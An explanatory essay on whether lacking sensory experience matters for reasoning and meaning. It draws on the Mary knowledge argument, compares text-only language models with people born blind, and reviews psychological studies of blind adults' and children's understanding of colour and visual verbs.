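# Whether Lacking First-Hand Experience Makes a Difference to Reasoning, Action or Meaning

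## What does experience give that a description does not?

People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, but a few things seem impossible to learn that way, such as what red looks like or how a toothache feels. Philosophers ask whether someone who has had such an experience knows something that a well-informed person without it does not. They also ask whether the difference affects what a person concludes, what they do, or what their words refer to. Both questions attracted a new audience when language models, computer programs that learn from written text, began to converse fluently about colours and pains. Critics of these models argue that a system that has never sensed anything must reason badly about the world, and that its words do not mean anything. These two claims need separate evidence, since a system might answer every question about red correctly even if its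 word "red" stood for nothing.

The standard vocabulary comes from *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A person is acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without inferring it or relying on any known truth. Someone looking at a table is acquainted with its colour. They can also state truths about the colour, such as that it is brown or rather dark, but Russell held that these truths do not make them know the colour itself any better than they did by seeing it. To know something by description is to know that exactly one thing fits a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". People who never met Bismarck know him in this way, for instance as the first Chancellor of the German Empire.

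Russell thought that description lets people know about things beyond their own experience, but that it depends on acquaintance, because a person can understand a proposition only if acquainted with all its parts. On this view, a being acquainted with nothing could not understand any proposition. But Russell held that one can be acquainted with memories, one's own thoughts and general ideas such as whiteness, so a being without senses might still be acquainted with something. Acquaintance by itself also does not amount to knowing a fact. *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a fish that may be aware of its pain but unable to form the belief that it is in pain.

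### Mary and the knowledge argument

Frank Jackson's thought experiment in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) is the best-known attempt to show that description leaves something out. Mary is a scientist who specialises in the neurophysiology of vision, but she lives in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She acquires all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths reach the retina and how the resulting signals lead the lungs and vocal cords to produce the sentence "The sky is blue". She also knows the functional role of every state along the way, meaning what causes it and what it causes in turn. Jackson took it to be obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time.

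The target was physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical. Jackson later laid out the reasoning, now called the knowledge argument, in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. While still in her room, Mary has every physical fact about other people.
2. She nevertheless lacks some knowledge about them, since she learns something about them when she gets out.
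3. Therefore some truths about people are not part of the physical account.

Jackson's argument concerns Mary's knowledge of other people's experiences. Everyone agrees that she has a new experience on her release, and before then there was no fact about her own experience of red for her to know. But Jackson argues that tomatoes had looked a certain way to other people all along, and that she had been unaware of it. He adds that sharper logic would not have helped, and that Mary will not say on her release that she could have worked it all out beforehand.

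Most of the controversy is about the second premise and what kind of learning it involves. Some physicalists reply that Mary gains an ability, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, and Jackson gave the argument up in the late 1990s, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* records. The case is useful even to people with no stake in physicalism, because whatever Mary lacks in the room is not ordinary ignorance that another lecture could fix.

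### Four things that seeing red supplies

Mary's release gives her several things at once, and arguments about experience easily slide from one to another.

Seeing red gives *information about the world*. Someone who looks at a tomato can learn that it is ripe. A friend could have told them the same thing, so this is the part of seeing that a description can most easily replace.

Experience also supplies a *detailed, picture-like representation*. Someone looking at a tomato sees many graded shades at once, side by side, whereas a sentence would include only a few of them. The experience can contain more detail than the viewer can judge. In an old puzzle about acquaintance, someone looks at a hen with exactly 48 speckles on one side and cannot tell it apart from a hen with 47 or 49.

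Experience also gives *new abilities*. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis listed the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. His earlier *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) includes the ability to predict one's own behaviour by imagining a situation. For example, someone who has tasted the yeast spread Vegemite can easily say whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis also described a machine that can have all the information about a pattern and still lack the ability to recognise it. The machine stores whatever facts people give it and reasons with them, but it can recognise a pattern only by making a template when someone shows it the pattern. If it is given a full description of a pattern it has never met, it can answer questions about the pattern but will fail to recognise it.

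Finally, experience has a *felt quality*, such as what it is like to see red. Philosophers call these qualities "qualia". Jackson's examples include the hurtfulness of pains and the itchiness of itches.

Ordinary sight provides information, a felt quality, a picture-like representation and new abilities together. The first three correspond to the strands that David Chalmers (2023) distinguishes within sensing in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*: input from the outside world, sensory experience and analog representation. Paradigm cases of sensing have all three, but each can be absent. A person who pictures a tomato with closed eyes has imagery without input. Unconscious perception takes in input without any experience of it. A digital sensor can register light and store the result as a list of numbers, without analog representation. Abilities have no matching strand because they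 are what a creature can do once it has sensed something.

Abilities and felt quality can also occur separately. Jackson's 1982 paper describes Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. He sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups and, after someone shuffles them, sorts them into the same groups again. His eyes distinguish two bands of wavelengths that other people's eyes do not. An instrument that distinguished those bands could sort the tomatoes equally well, but this would not show that it experienced anything.

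The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* recounts a case by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin that separates felt quality from information. Marianna, like Mary, grows up without seeing colour. She then moves to a place with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but nothing whose usual colour she could identify from her studies. When she is shown red, blue, green and yellow slides, she comes to know four felt qualities. She may still wonder which of them other people have when they look at a clear sky, and she may guess wrong. She finds out only when she sees the sky herself. Mary takes both steps at once, so the difference between them is hard to see in her story.

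### Three reasoners who lack different things

Discussions of missing experience draw on people born blind, language models and imaginary beings called zombies, but these cases are poor substitutes for one another.

People who are *congenitally blind* (blind from birth) have no visual input and no visual experience to remember. They do have touch, hearing, smell, bodily sensation and an ordinary conscious life, and they have talked with sighted people since childhood. Touch also gives them direct access to shape and distance. If they reason well about colour, that is good evidence that reasoning about colour does not require colour experience, but it is no evidence that reasoning is possible without any experience.

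A *text-only model*, which is a language model trained without images, sound or action, lacks far more. Its training starts with predicting the next word, over and over, across an enormous quantity of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make better predictions more likely. Georgetown University's research centre CSET calls this step pre-training in *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, and notes that it is only one of several steps in building a system such as ChatGPT.

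To work with words at all, the program needs them as numbers. A *word vector* is a list of numbers that stands for a word and reflects the company the word keeps. Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the idea with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never met it, but who finds it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty", as "spinach" is elsewhere, will guess that it names a leafy green vegetable, and will be right. A program can do something similar by counting. These are some of the textbook's counts of how often three words turn up near four others in Wikipedia:

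| | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 | 4 |

Each row is a small vector. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which for counts like these runs from 0 (no shared neighbours) to 1 (the same neighbours in the same proportions). Over these four columns, the cosine is about 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry" and about 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital". Real vectors are much longer, and language models learn theirs during training instead of tallying neighbours, but the same principle applies. A vector for "red" reflects how people write about red things, and most of those people can see, so their sight has indirectly shaped the numbers.

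Whether such a model senses anything depends on which strand is meant. Text is an input, so the model has a sense on the loosest definition, but it has no analog representation of the usual sort, and whether it has any experience is in doubt. A *multimodal model*, which also trains on images, sound or other data, differs less than it may seem. Chalmers observes that image files do bring in information from the environment, but they are normally digital, and he finds it far from obvious that these models have experience. Adding pictures therefore changes what information a model gets, and perhaps its abilities, but does not settle whether there is any felt quality.

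In philosophy, a *zombie* is an imagined being physically identical to a person but with no experience. It has the same eyes and brain as its human double, so it sorts tomatoes and says "what a lovely red" just as the human does. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being is possible. The example is useful here because, unlike any actual case, it removes only the felt quality of experience.

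| | Information about red | Picture-like representation | Abilities | Felt quality of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary in her room | Every physical fact | Shape and brightness, no hue | Cannot recognise red by looking | None |
| Person blind from birth | Other people's reports, and inferences from them | Shape through touch, nothing visual | Cannot recognise red by looking | None |
| Text-only model | Whatever its training text contains | None of the usual sort | Can use the word, has no view of the thing | In doubt |
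| Zombie | All the physical facts its double has | Same as its double | Same as its double, judged by behaviour | None |

### Why a fair test needs matched information

Suppose a sighted person correctly answers a question about the colour of a fruit and a blind person gets it wrong. The felt quality of colour might explain the difference, but so might facts that people rarely mention and the sighted person has learned from seeing a lot of fruit. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to compare two people with *matched information*, meaning that they know the same facts but only one has had the experience.

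Philosophers have imagined such pairs since before Mary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Meehl in 1966 described two people with complete neurophysiological knowledge, one of them blind from birth, and found it intuitive that the blind one does not know what red looks like. Herbert Feigl in 1958 imagined a Martian with no compassion or piety who studies human beings at a solemn commemoration. Feigl supposed, for the sake of argument, that the Martian could predict everything the people there would do and say, but it would still lack the imagery and empathy that come from having had such feelings. In both stories something other than a correct answer is missing, and we can see this only because the facts are matched.

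Defenders of the knowledge argument hold that what red looks like is itself a fact, so someone who has never seen red lacks at least one fact that someone who has seen it knows. On this view, the two can be matched only on the facts that statements can convey. The test is then whether any part of the reasoner's performance depends on the remaining facts.

In real cases, those who lack an experience rarely have a complete description of it either. Blind people learn about colour only what sighted people happen to tell them. A text-only model has read more about colour than any person could, but only what somebody wrote down. Its whole construction also differs from a person's, so it is hard to tell whether lacking experience explains how well or badly it does. Comparing two models is cleaner, but a multimodal model may beat a text-only one because the pictures contained facts missing from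 the text. To correct for this, Chalmers proposes writing out all the image data as text and training the text-only model on it. He expects that the two models would then perform about equally on questions posed in words, if they are powerful enough and alike in size and design. This prediction rests on general considerations, and it leaves open whether the models differ in experience.

The remedy would not work on people. A computer handles both a picture and a written list of its colour values as strings of binary digits, and a powerful model can easily translate between them. Human brains process images and language differently, and a person who heard the list read aloud would have the information but could do little with it. Lewis made the same point about the pattern-recognising machine, which has the facts about the unseen pattern but not "in usable form". If a blind person did worse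 than a sighted person with the same facts, the cause might therefore be the form in which the facts arrived, and we could learn little about felt quality from the result.

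## What do people born blind know about colour and sight?

The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no amount of explanation would bring a blind person to understand light and colour. Someone blind from birth might learn to say, correctly, that marigolds are yellow, but might also think that "yellow" was a word for the flower's texture. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye*, report that early educational psychologists called blind people's words for colours and light "verbalisms", because they thought the words had no meaning for the people using them.

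Part of Locke's claim is hard to dispute, since a person who has never seen anything does not know what yellow looks like. The rest implies a prediction about reasoning. If talk conveys only isolated facts, a blind person should do best on questions someone has already answered for them, such as what colour marigolds are. They should do badly on questions that require understanding, such as why marigolds are that colour, or whether an unfamiliar flower will be the same colour on every plant.

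Psychologists have tested this prediction on children and adults. Their experiments test several kinds of understanding, from knowing which colours are alike to working out the colour of something new, but not the felt quality of colour. The participants answer in words, ratings or gestures, and the researchers compare those answers with what sighted people say.

### How blind children use "look" and "see"

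The classic study of blind children's visual words is Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's *Language and Experience* (1985). When the researchers told Kelli, a blind four-year-old, to look, she held out her hands to examine something. When they asked her to make it so that her mother could not see an object, she hid it in her pocket. She took "look" to mean exploring with her hands when it applied to her, but she understood that her mother could "see" at a distance and that cloth could block her view. Kelli also understood that colour is a property of physical objects, and that sighted people could perceive it but she could not. A child who took colour for a kind of texture would expect to find it with her fingers, so Kelli was not making Locke's mistake.

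Landau and Gleitman proposed that children get part of these meanings from the grammar of the sentences they hear. English speakers say "look at the dog" but never "see at the dog", and "I see that it is raining" but never "I look that it is raining". A child who picks up these patterns has evidence that looking is directed at an object and that seeing is a way to learn a fact. Sighted children can use the same evidence.

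Landau and Gleitman's blind children began to say "look" and "see" at about the same age as sighted children, but a larger and more recent study found that blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. It paired each of 36 blind children, aged about one to nearly five, with two sighted children who had the same total vocabulary, so a generally slower start in language cannot explain the difference. The checklist does not measure how well a child understands the words, so the result is compatible with Kelli's skill. Lack of sight seems to make children less likely to say visual words early, but not to prevent them from learning those words.

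### A colour wheel made from words

A person can know that colours are seen with the eyes and still know very little about any particular colour. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, examined whether blind people know which colours are similar to each other. She tested three groups of 16 students from colleges in and around New York. One group had been blind from birth, one had lost their sight later, typically at about 15, and one could see. The groups had almost the same average verbal IQ.

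Each student received 36 cards, typed or in braille, one for each possible pair of nine colour names: red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet. Marmor asked the students to rank the pairs from most to least similar, counting two colours as similar if they blended into each other, as white blends through grey into black.

A computer program then turned each group's rankings into a map, using a method called multidimensional scaling. This method represents each colour name as a point and arranges the points so that the distances between them match the rankings as closely as possible, with more similar colours closer together. Suppose someone judges that orange lies between red and yellow, yellow between orange and green, and so on through blue to violet. These judgements would fit on a straight line from red to violet. But if the same person also judges violet to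 be quite close to red, a straight line no longer works, because it puts those two colours furthest apart. On a flat surface, the line can bend until its ends nearly meet. The program has no information about light or paint, so it will produce a circle only if the rankings imply one.

All three groups' rankings produced a circle, with the names in roughly the order of the spectrum. The wheel from the students born blind differed only in that two pairs of neighbours had changed places, gold with yellow and purple with violet. It also fitted their judgements less well. These are the shares of the variation in each group's judgements that maps of different kinds accounted for:

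| | Line | Flat map | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 55% | 79% | 81% |
| Blinded later | 48% | 72% | 76% |
| Blind from birth | 27% | 44% | 51% |

The students born blind fitted their shared map less closely than the sighted students fitted theirs, and they differed widely from one another. Their map accounted for more than half of the variation in the rankings of only seven of the 16, whereas the sighted group's map did so for every sighted student. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had earlier tested six blind adults and found no colour wheel, only a cluster of warm colours and a cluster of cool ones. Marmor's larger sample shows that some people, though not necessarily all, learn the finer relations between colours without sight.

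A student could have produced the wheel by reciting the colours of the rainbow. But the five students born blind who reported using the rainbow or a similar model produced a wheel no better than that of the ten who reported not using one. The students said they had learned about colours mainly from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from talk about how to dress for sighted company.

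Marmor's task tests knowledge of how colour names relate to one another. She noted that this is only one part of a word's meaning, and that if the blind students gained sight, they still could not point to the red things. The wheel also does not show how colours look, even when sighted people produce it. Shepard and Susan Chipman observed in 1970 that people easily report that orange is more like red than like blue, but can say nothing significant about the experience of orange itself.

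Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2021) asked blind and sighted people to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and slow to fast. The two groups gave similar answers, putting blue towards cold and red towards hot, for example. Campbell and colleagues note that the contexts in which people ordinarily use colour words predicted both groups' ratings. This makes the task a fairly weak test of understanding, because a person who often hears "red" near "hot" could answer well without knowing why the two go together. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

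Blind people appear to know that a colour comes in degrees. Bedny and Kim, in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults how natural various comparisons sounded. Both groups found it most natural to call a red mug redder than another red mug, less natural to call it redder than a purple one, and least natural to call it redder than a blue one. To answer this way, a person must know that red things vary in how red they are, and that purple is near enough to red for the comparison to make some sense. The similarity of the colours affected the sighted participants' ratings more than the blind participants'.

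### Peeking, staring and sparkling

Unlike colour names, many visual verbs describe events with a duration, a purpose or a rhythm, which a blind person knows from other senses. Landau and Gleitman asked a woman blind from birth to define twenty visual verbs. She explained that noticing something means perceiving and understanding it as well as seeing it, and that someone could sit on a rocking chair without noticing its colour.

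Definitions are hard to compare numerically, and people leave much of what they know out of them. Bedny and colleagues therefore asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, from 1 to 7. Each participant rated 2,041 pairs, which took six to eight hours over several weeks. A separate group of 266 sighted people rated portions of the list online. Their ratings provided a standard for comparison, since even two groups of sighted people will not agree perfectly.

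By that standard, blindness made no detectable difference to ratings of the visual verbs. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the blind participants' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the online group's, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The sighted participants' correlation was 0.84. For verbs of giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glow", the correlations were 0.93 for the blind participants and 0.91 for the sighted ones. Individual blind people also agreed with one another as closely as sighted people did, in contrast to the wide spread in Marmor's colour rankings.

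The ratings also reveal which distinctions people were making. Both groups separated brief looks ("peek", "glance", "glimpse") from long, intense ones ("stare", "gawk", "leer"). When the researchers made maps of the light verbs, two dimensions emerged in both groups, brightness and steadiness:

| | Steady | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|
| Intense | blaze | flash |
| Faint | glow | twinkle |

The blind participants also distinguished verbs of seeing from verbs of touching and from general verbs such as "investigate". Kelli had taken "look" as an instruction to use her hands, but the survey did not specify who was looking. When this is unspecified, blind adults seem to assume, as sighted adults do, that the person can see.

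Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the blind participants relied only on which words tend to occur together in other people's speech, partly because similarity ratings of this kind correlate with performance on other tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird, and partly because blind people define and use the verbs sensibly. However, the ratings alone cannot rule this out, because a program can also produce similarity scores using word vectors built only from which words occur together.

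Blind and sighted people might also give the same ratings while representing the meaning differently. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (Dutriaux and Bottini, 2025) tested whether hand posture affects memory for phrases about seeing. In thelab, 25 early-blind and 25 sighted Italian speakers memorised phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", sometimes with their hands resting on a table and sometimes with their hands behind their back. Both groups remembered action phrases worse when they had learned them with their hands behind their back. Posture affected memory for vision phrases only in the blind group, which suggests that seeing has some connection with handling for them. But keeping their hands behind their back improved blind participants' memory for these phrases, when the researchers had expected it to make their memory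 worse. The experiment is therefore evidence of some difference between the groups, but only uncertain support for the theory behind it.

### Predicting the colours of things nobody has seen

Judy Kim and colleagues tested Locke's prediction most directly in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). They asked 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults both kinds of question that Locke's view separates, those about colour facts that someone could simply state and those that require reasoning about colour.

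The blind participants agreed less about the usual colours of objects, although Locke expected such facts to be easy for blind people to learn. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that when participants named the usual colour of each of 54 objects, only half of the blind participants said "yellow" for a banana, compared with practically all of the sighted participants.

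The reasoning questions were about whether two things of the same kind, chosen at random, would have the same colour. Both groups thought this likely for natural things, such as two strawberries, and for manufactured things whose colour serves a purpose, such as two stop signs. They thought it less likely for manufactured things whose colour serves no purpose, such as two books or two cars. A control question was about whether two people would do the same thing with an object. Participants thought this more likely for manufactured things, such as cars, than for natural things, such as leaves, so they were not simply assuming that natural things are uniform in every respect.

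People asked about familiar objects might still be recalling what others had told them, so Kim and colleagues invented an island with its own ecology, language, tools and customs, and described things that no participant could have heard of. Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* gives two examples, a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. After each description, participants rated how likely another object of the same kind was to have the same colour.

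Nobody has told the participant anything about gems on this island, but they can reason that a gem is a natural thing and that its colour probably comes from what it is made of. Another gem of the same kind would be made of the same stuff, so it is probably green too. The gadget is different because somebody made it and chose its colour. If yellow does nothing to help it work, the next maker could just as well have chosen blue, so the rating should be lower. If the colour served a purpose, such as making the gadget easy to find, makers would have a reason to keep it, and the rating should be higher.

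Blind and sighted participants gave the same pattern of ratings, and the two groups did not differ measurably on the invented objects. With real objects, blind participants distinguished a little less sharply between natural things and plain manufactured ones. The invented objects are the better test of reasoning because sighted people have no memories of them. Both groups hear the same description and so have nearly the same information, though only the sighted group has ever seen a colour.

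The gem question has a weakness. Someone who made Locke's mistake, and took "green" for a kind of texture, could give the same answer for the same reason, since gems of one kind probably feel alike too. Participants' explanations help to rule this out, because they show what people think colour is. Kim and colleagues asked why real objects have the colours they do. For natural things, about a third of each group said they just are that way, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects whose colour has a purpose, about half of each group appealed to convention, and about a quarter said the colour makes the object easier to see, which would make no sense if they thought colour was a texture.

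Blind participants sometimes got a fact wrong but gave a good explanation for it. All the sighted participants said polar bears are white to blend in with the snow. Quite a few of the blind participants said the bears are black, to absorb heat and stay warm. This answer draws on two correct ideas, that an animal's colour can help it survive and that dark surfaces absorb heat. Bedny, the study's senior author, concludes that conversation conveys an in-depth understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts, which is the opposite of what Locke's view predicts.

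Understanding colour also includes knowing how people choose colour words. A blueberry is pale inside, yet people call it blue. In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny described new objects to 20 adults born blind and 15 sighted adults, and asked them to choose between two colour labels for each. Some objects were different colours outside and inside, and some changed colour between day and night. Both groups usually chose the outside colour and the daytime colour, but they chose the night-time colour when an object was meant for use at night. The blind participants, like the sighted ones, took into account who would be looking at an object, when, and what it was for.

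Knowing an object's purpose can also help people estimate how colourful it is. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting on the other. Both groups gave higher numbers to the objects that benefit from being colourful, and the effect was the same size in both. Across individual objects, blind participants' estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants.

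Hauptman and colleagues argue that blind people work out the answer from what the maker was trying to achieve. They report that blind participants' estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be to each object, with a correlation of 0.82. But the correlation was 0.84 for sighted participants, who could have been remembering objects they had seen, so it does not on its own show that anyone was reasoning from purpose. The reasons people gave are stronger evidence. Asked about the fairy-tale book, one sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

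## Where does blind people's knowledge of colour fall short, and why?

Blind people reason about the colours of unfamiliar objects much as sighted people do, but they often do not know the colours of familiar things, such as bananas or polar bears. One possible reason is that nobody told them. Another is that they have heard such facts but seldom think of them, because colour plays little part in what they do. A third is that they lack something only sight can supply.

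Blind people's knowledge of colour could fall short for three reasons. If they have never heard a fact, telling them should close the gap. If they know the fact but it is not salient to them, they should answer correctly when asked about it directly, but overlook it when a question does not mention colour. If the experience itself is necessary, they should still do worse than sighted people when they have the same facts and are thinking about them. Only the third explanation would show that acquaintance with colour contributes to reasoning.

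### Sorting thirty animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals, in braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated what share of each group had put the two in the same pile. They then measured how closely the blind group's figures followed the sighted group's, and how closely each person's piles followed those of the sighted group.

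| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average sighted person's correlation with the sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average blind person's correlation with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The difference between blind and sighted people was small enough to be due to chance for shape, but very large for colour. Sighted people consistently made a white pile (polar bear, sheep, swan), a pink pile (pig, flamingo) and several others, but blind people did not. The blind participants also agreed little with one another, with an average correlation of only 0.18 between each person and the blind group. They therefore did not share a mistaken picture of animal colours, and most seem to have had little settled knowledge of them.

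Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, which is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. They should then know most about whatever is easiest to describe, and colour was the easiest. Kim and colleagues asked the sighted participants to label their piles and calculated an index of how consistently they used the same few words. The index was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. People gave colour piles labels such as "white" or "black and white", but their labels for shape piles were long and varied, and often mentioned features, such as four legs, that fitted several piles equally well.

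### Working out what an animal looks like

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people learn about animals' appearance mainly by inferring it from the kind of animal. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird, and that birds have wings and feathers, can work out much of what an ostrich looks like without hearing it described. The same reasoning helps little with colour, because birds vary in colour. Swans are white, crows are black and flamingos are pink.

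The blind participants' mistakes are good evidence for this view. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape from the others, 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two are tall and long-necked. But 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. In another task, 30% of the blind participants said elephants have fur, and half said hippos do, while almost all the sighted participants said both have bare skin. Fur is a sensible guess for a mammal. Inference can also be more accurate than looking. Most blind participants said sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted participants said sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

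Some blind participants may have used the same strategy when sorting by colour, grouping animals by kinship when they did not know an animal's colour. The blind group's colour piles correlated weakly with how closely the animals are related in evolution (0.21), whereas the sighted group's piles showed practically no correlation (0.03).

Inference from kind explains why blind people did well on shape and texture, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't simply learned that flamingos are pink. Kim and colleagues considered the possibility, which goes back to Locke, that facts about colour are harder to remember without experience of colour. A blind person who hears that a statue is round can connect the word with round things they have held, but if they hear that it is white, they can only link the word "white" to the word "statue". The researchers could not fully rule this out, though they noted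 that blind people do learn other things about colour.

Blind people also seem to retain some colour facts well. Most agree that school buses are yellow, which, as Hauptman and colleagues observe, they can learn only if somebody tells them. Kelli, the blind four-year-old, knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. These examples suggest that people can retain such facts without experiencing colour. The gaps in their knowledge are more likely to arise because people had mentioned the colour of school buses and the family dog, but had said much less about the colour of a rhino.

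Blind people may also know somewhat less about animals in general. The blind participants rated the animals as less familiar, and individual blind participants agreed less with the sighted group even when sorting animals by diet rather than colour. But this is unlikely to be the main reason for the low agreement on colour, since the two groups' overall sortings by diet still correlated at 0.78.

### Do people say what colour things are?

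The argument from ease of description assumes that people often say what they could easily say, but they may have little reason to mention an object's typical colour. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, suggest that few writers bother to say something as obvious as that a strawberry is red. A blind reader may therefore never learn the colour, which sighted readers can fill in for themselves.

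In a dispute over the animal study, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan checked this against actual text. *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* measured how close the word vectors for different animals were to one another, and whether, for example, "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The text encoded animals' colours much less than their shapes, even though colours are easier to name. We would expect this if people usually don't mention typical colours, and it supports the simplest explanation of the gap, which is that blind people have not heard the facts.

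Lewis and colleagues also argued that blind people might learn about appearance by absorbing patterns in language, because their programs had no built-in machinery for inference, yet the vectors partly reproduced the judgements of both blind and sighted people. They found the same with verbs such as "sparkle" and "twinkle". Similarity scores from text correlated at 0.63 with blind people's ratings and 0.59 with sighted people's. Blind people could therefore have picked up part of what they know about these verbs from word patterns alone, although their ratings correlated much more closely with sighted people's, at 0.90.

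Kim, Elli and Bedny replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019). They accepted that language is probably a key source of blind people's knowledge, but not that people learn that lions have fur by tracking how often "lion" appears in the same contexts as "fur". The text program made mistakes that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. It also predicted the blind group's colour piles better than the sighted group's. Lewis and colleagues had taken its success with the blind group as a sign that language conveys some colour information. Kim and colleagues suggested that the program might instead have matched the blind group because both relied partly on which animals are related.

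Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If they are right, the poor agreement on colour is no evidence against learning from descriptions, because there were hardly any to learn from. Blind people might remember every colour fact they hear and still sort the cards badly. To find out whether blind people are worse at retaining such facts, researchers would have to teach blind and sighted people the colours of unfamiliar animals and test them later.

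Written language contains at least some of the facts. Hauptman and colleagues report that a text-only version of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls. But it learned from far more text than anyone could read. Some smaller models give green as the colour of a banana, because people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. Blind people do not seem to make this kind of mistake, even though what they hear about colours is presumably just as skewed. They may discount a remark about a green banana because they understand why someone would make it.

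Blind people know the associations between colours and other qualities better than they know facts about particular animals. Sighted people might link red with heat because they have seen embers glow, but van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, argued that patterns of word use also encode such links. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, investigated which sentences produce these patterns. They trained word vectors on a large collection of fiction and calculated, for instance, whether the vector for "blue" pointed more towards "hot" or "cold". The results predicted both blind and sighted people's ratings on Saysani's colour scales.

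The researchers then deleted sentences from the collection and trained the vectors again. Removing every sentence in which a colour word appeared together with one of the adjectives, such as "His lips were blue with cold", made no meaningful difference. The predictions became much worse when they removed sentences containing a third word that connects the two, such as "ice" for blue and cold. They had found these connecting words by asking 100 sighted students what came to mind for each colour and adjective. The amount of text lost does not seem to explain the drop, because this deletion removed 31% of the text, while another removed 80% and worsened the predictions less.

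A blind person could learn that blue is cold without ever reading it, by reading in one place that ice is cold and in another that it is blue. Thousands of sentences can contribute to such an association. There are probably far fewer indirect clues to the colour of a hippo, so a blind person who misses the few direct statements has little other evidence.

Blind people may use word patterns more than sighted people do. Anceresi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 21 early-blind and 21 sighted Italian speakers heard real and invented words and decided as fast as possible which were real. Both groups recognised a word faster when it had close neighbours in meaning, as measured by word vectors, and the effect was stronger in the blind group. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the task did not test knowledge of colour.

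### Knowing a colour without using it

Some blind people know the colours of things but do not take them into account when judging similarity. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar everyday things are. Kim and colleagues report that the two groups' judgements of common objects were very close, with a correlation above 0.88. But when comparing fruits and vegetables, sighted people were influenced by colour and blind people were not, even those who could correctly say that a banana is yellow.

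These participants had heard the fact and remembered it, so ignorance cannot explain the difference. The difference fits the idea that colour is not salient to them. A sighted shopper uses colour to find lemons and judge whether tomatoes are ripe, but a blind shopper does both by touch and smell, and so has little reason to group fruit by colour. This explanation does not work for the animal study, because the researchers told participants to sort by colour, which gave anyone who knew the colours every reason to use them.

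Seeing colours could still be what makes them salient. If so, experience would affect what people think of without giving them any premise that a blind person lacks. A blind person who decided to take colour into account could reach the same conclusion as a sighted one.

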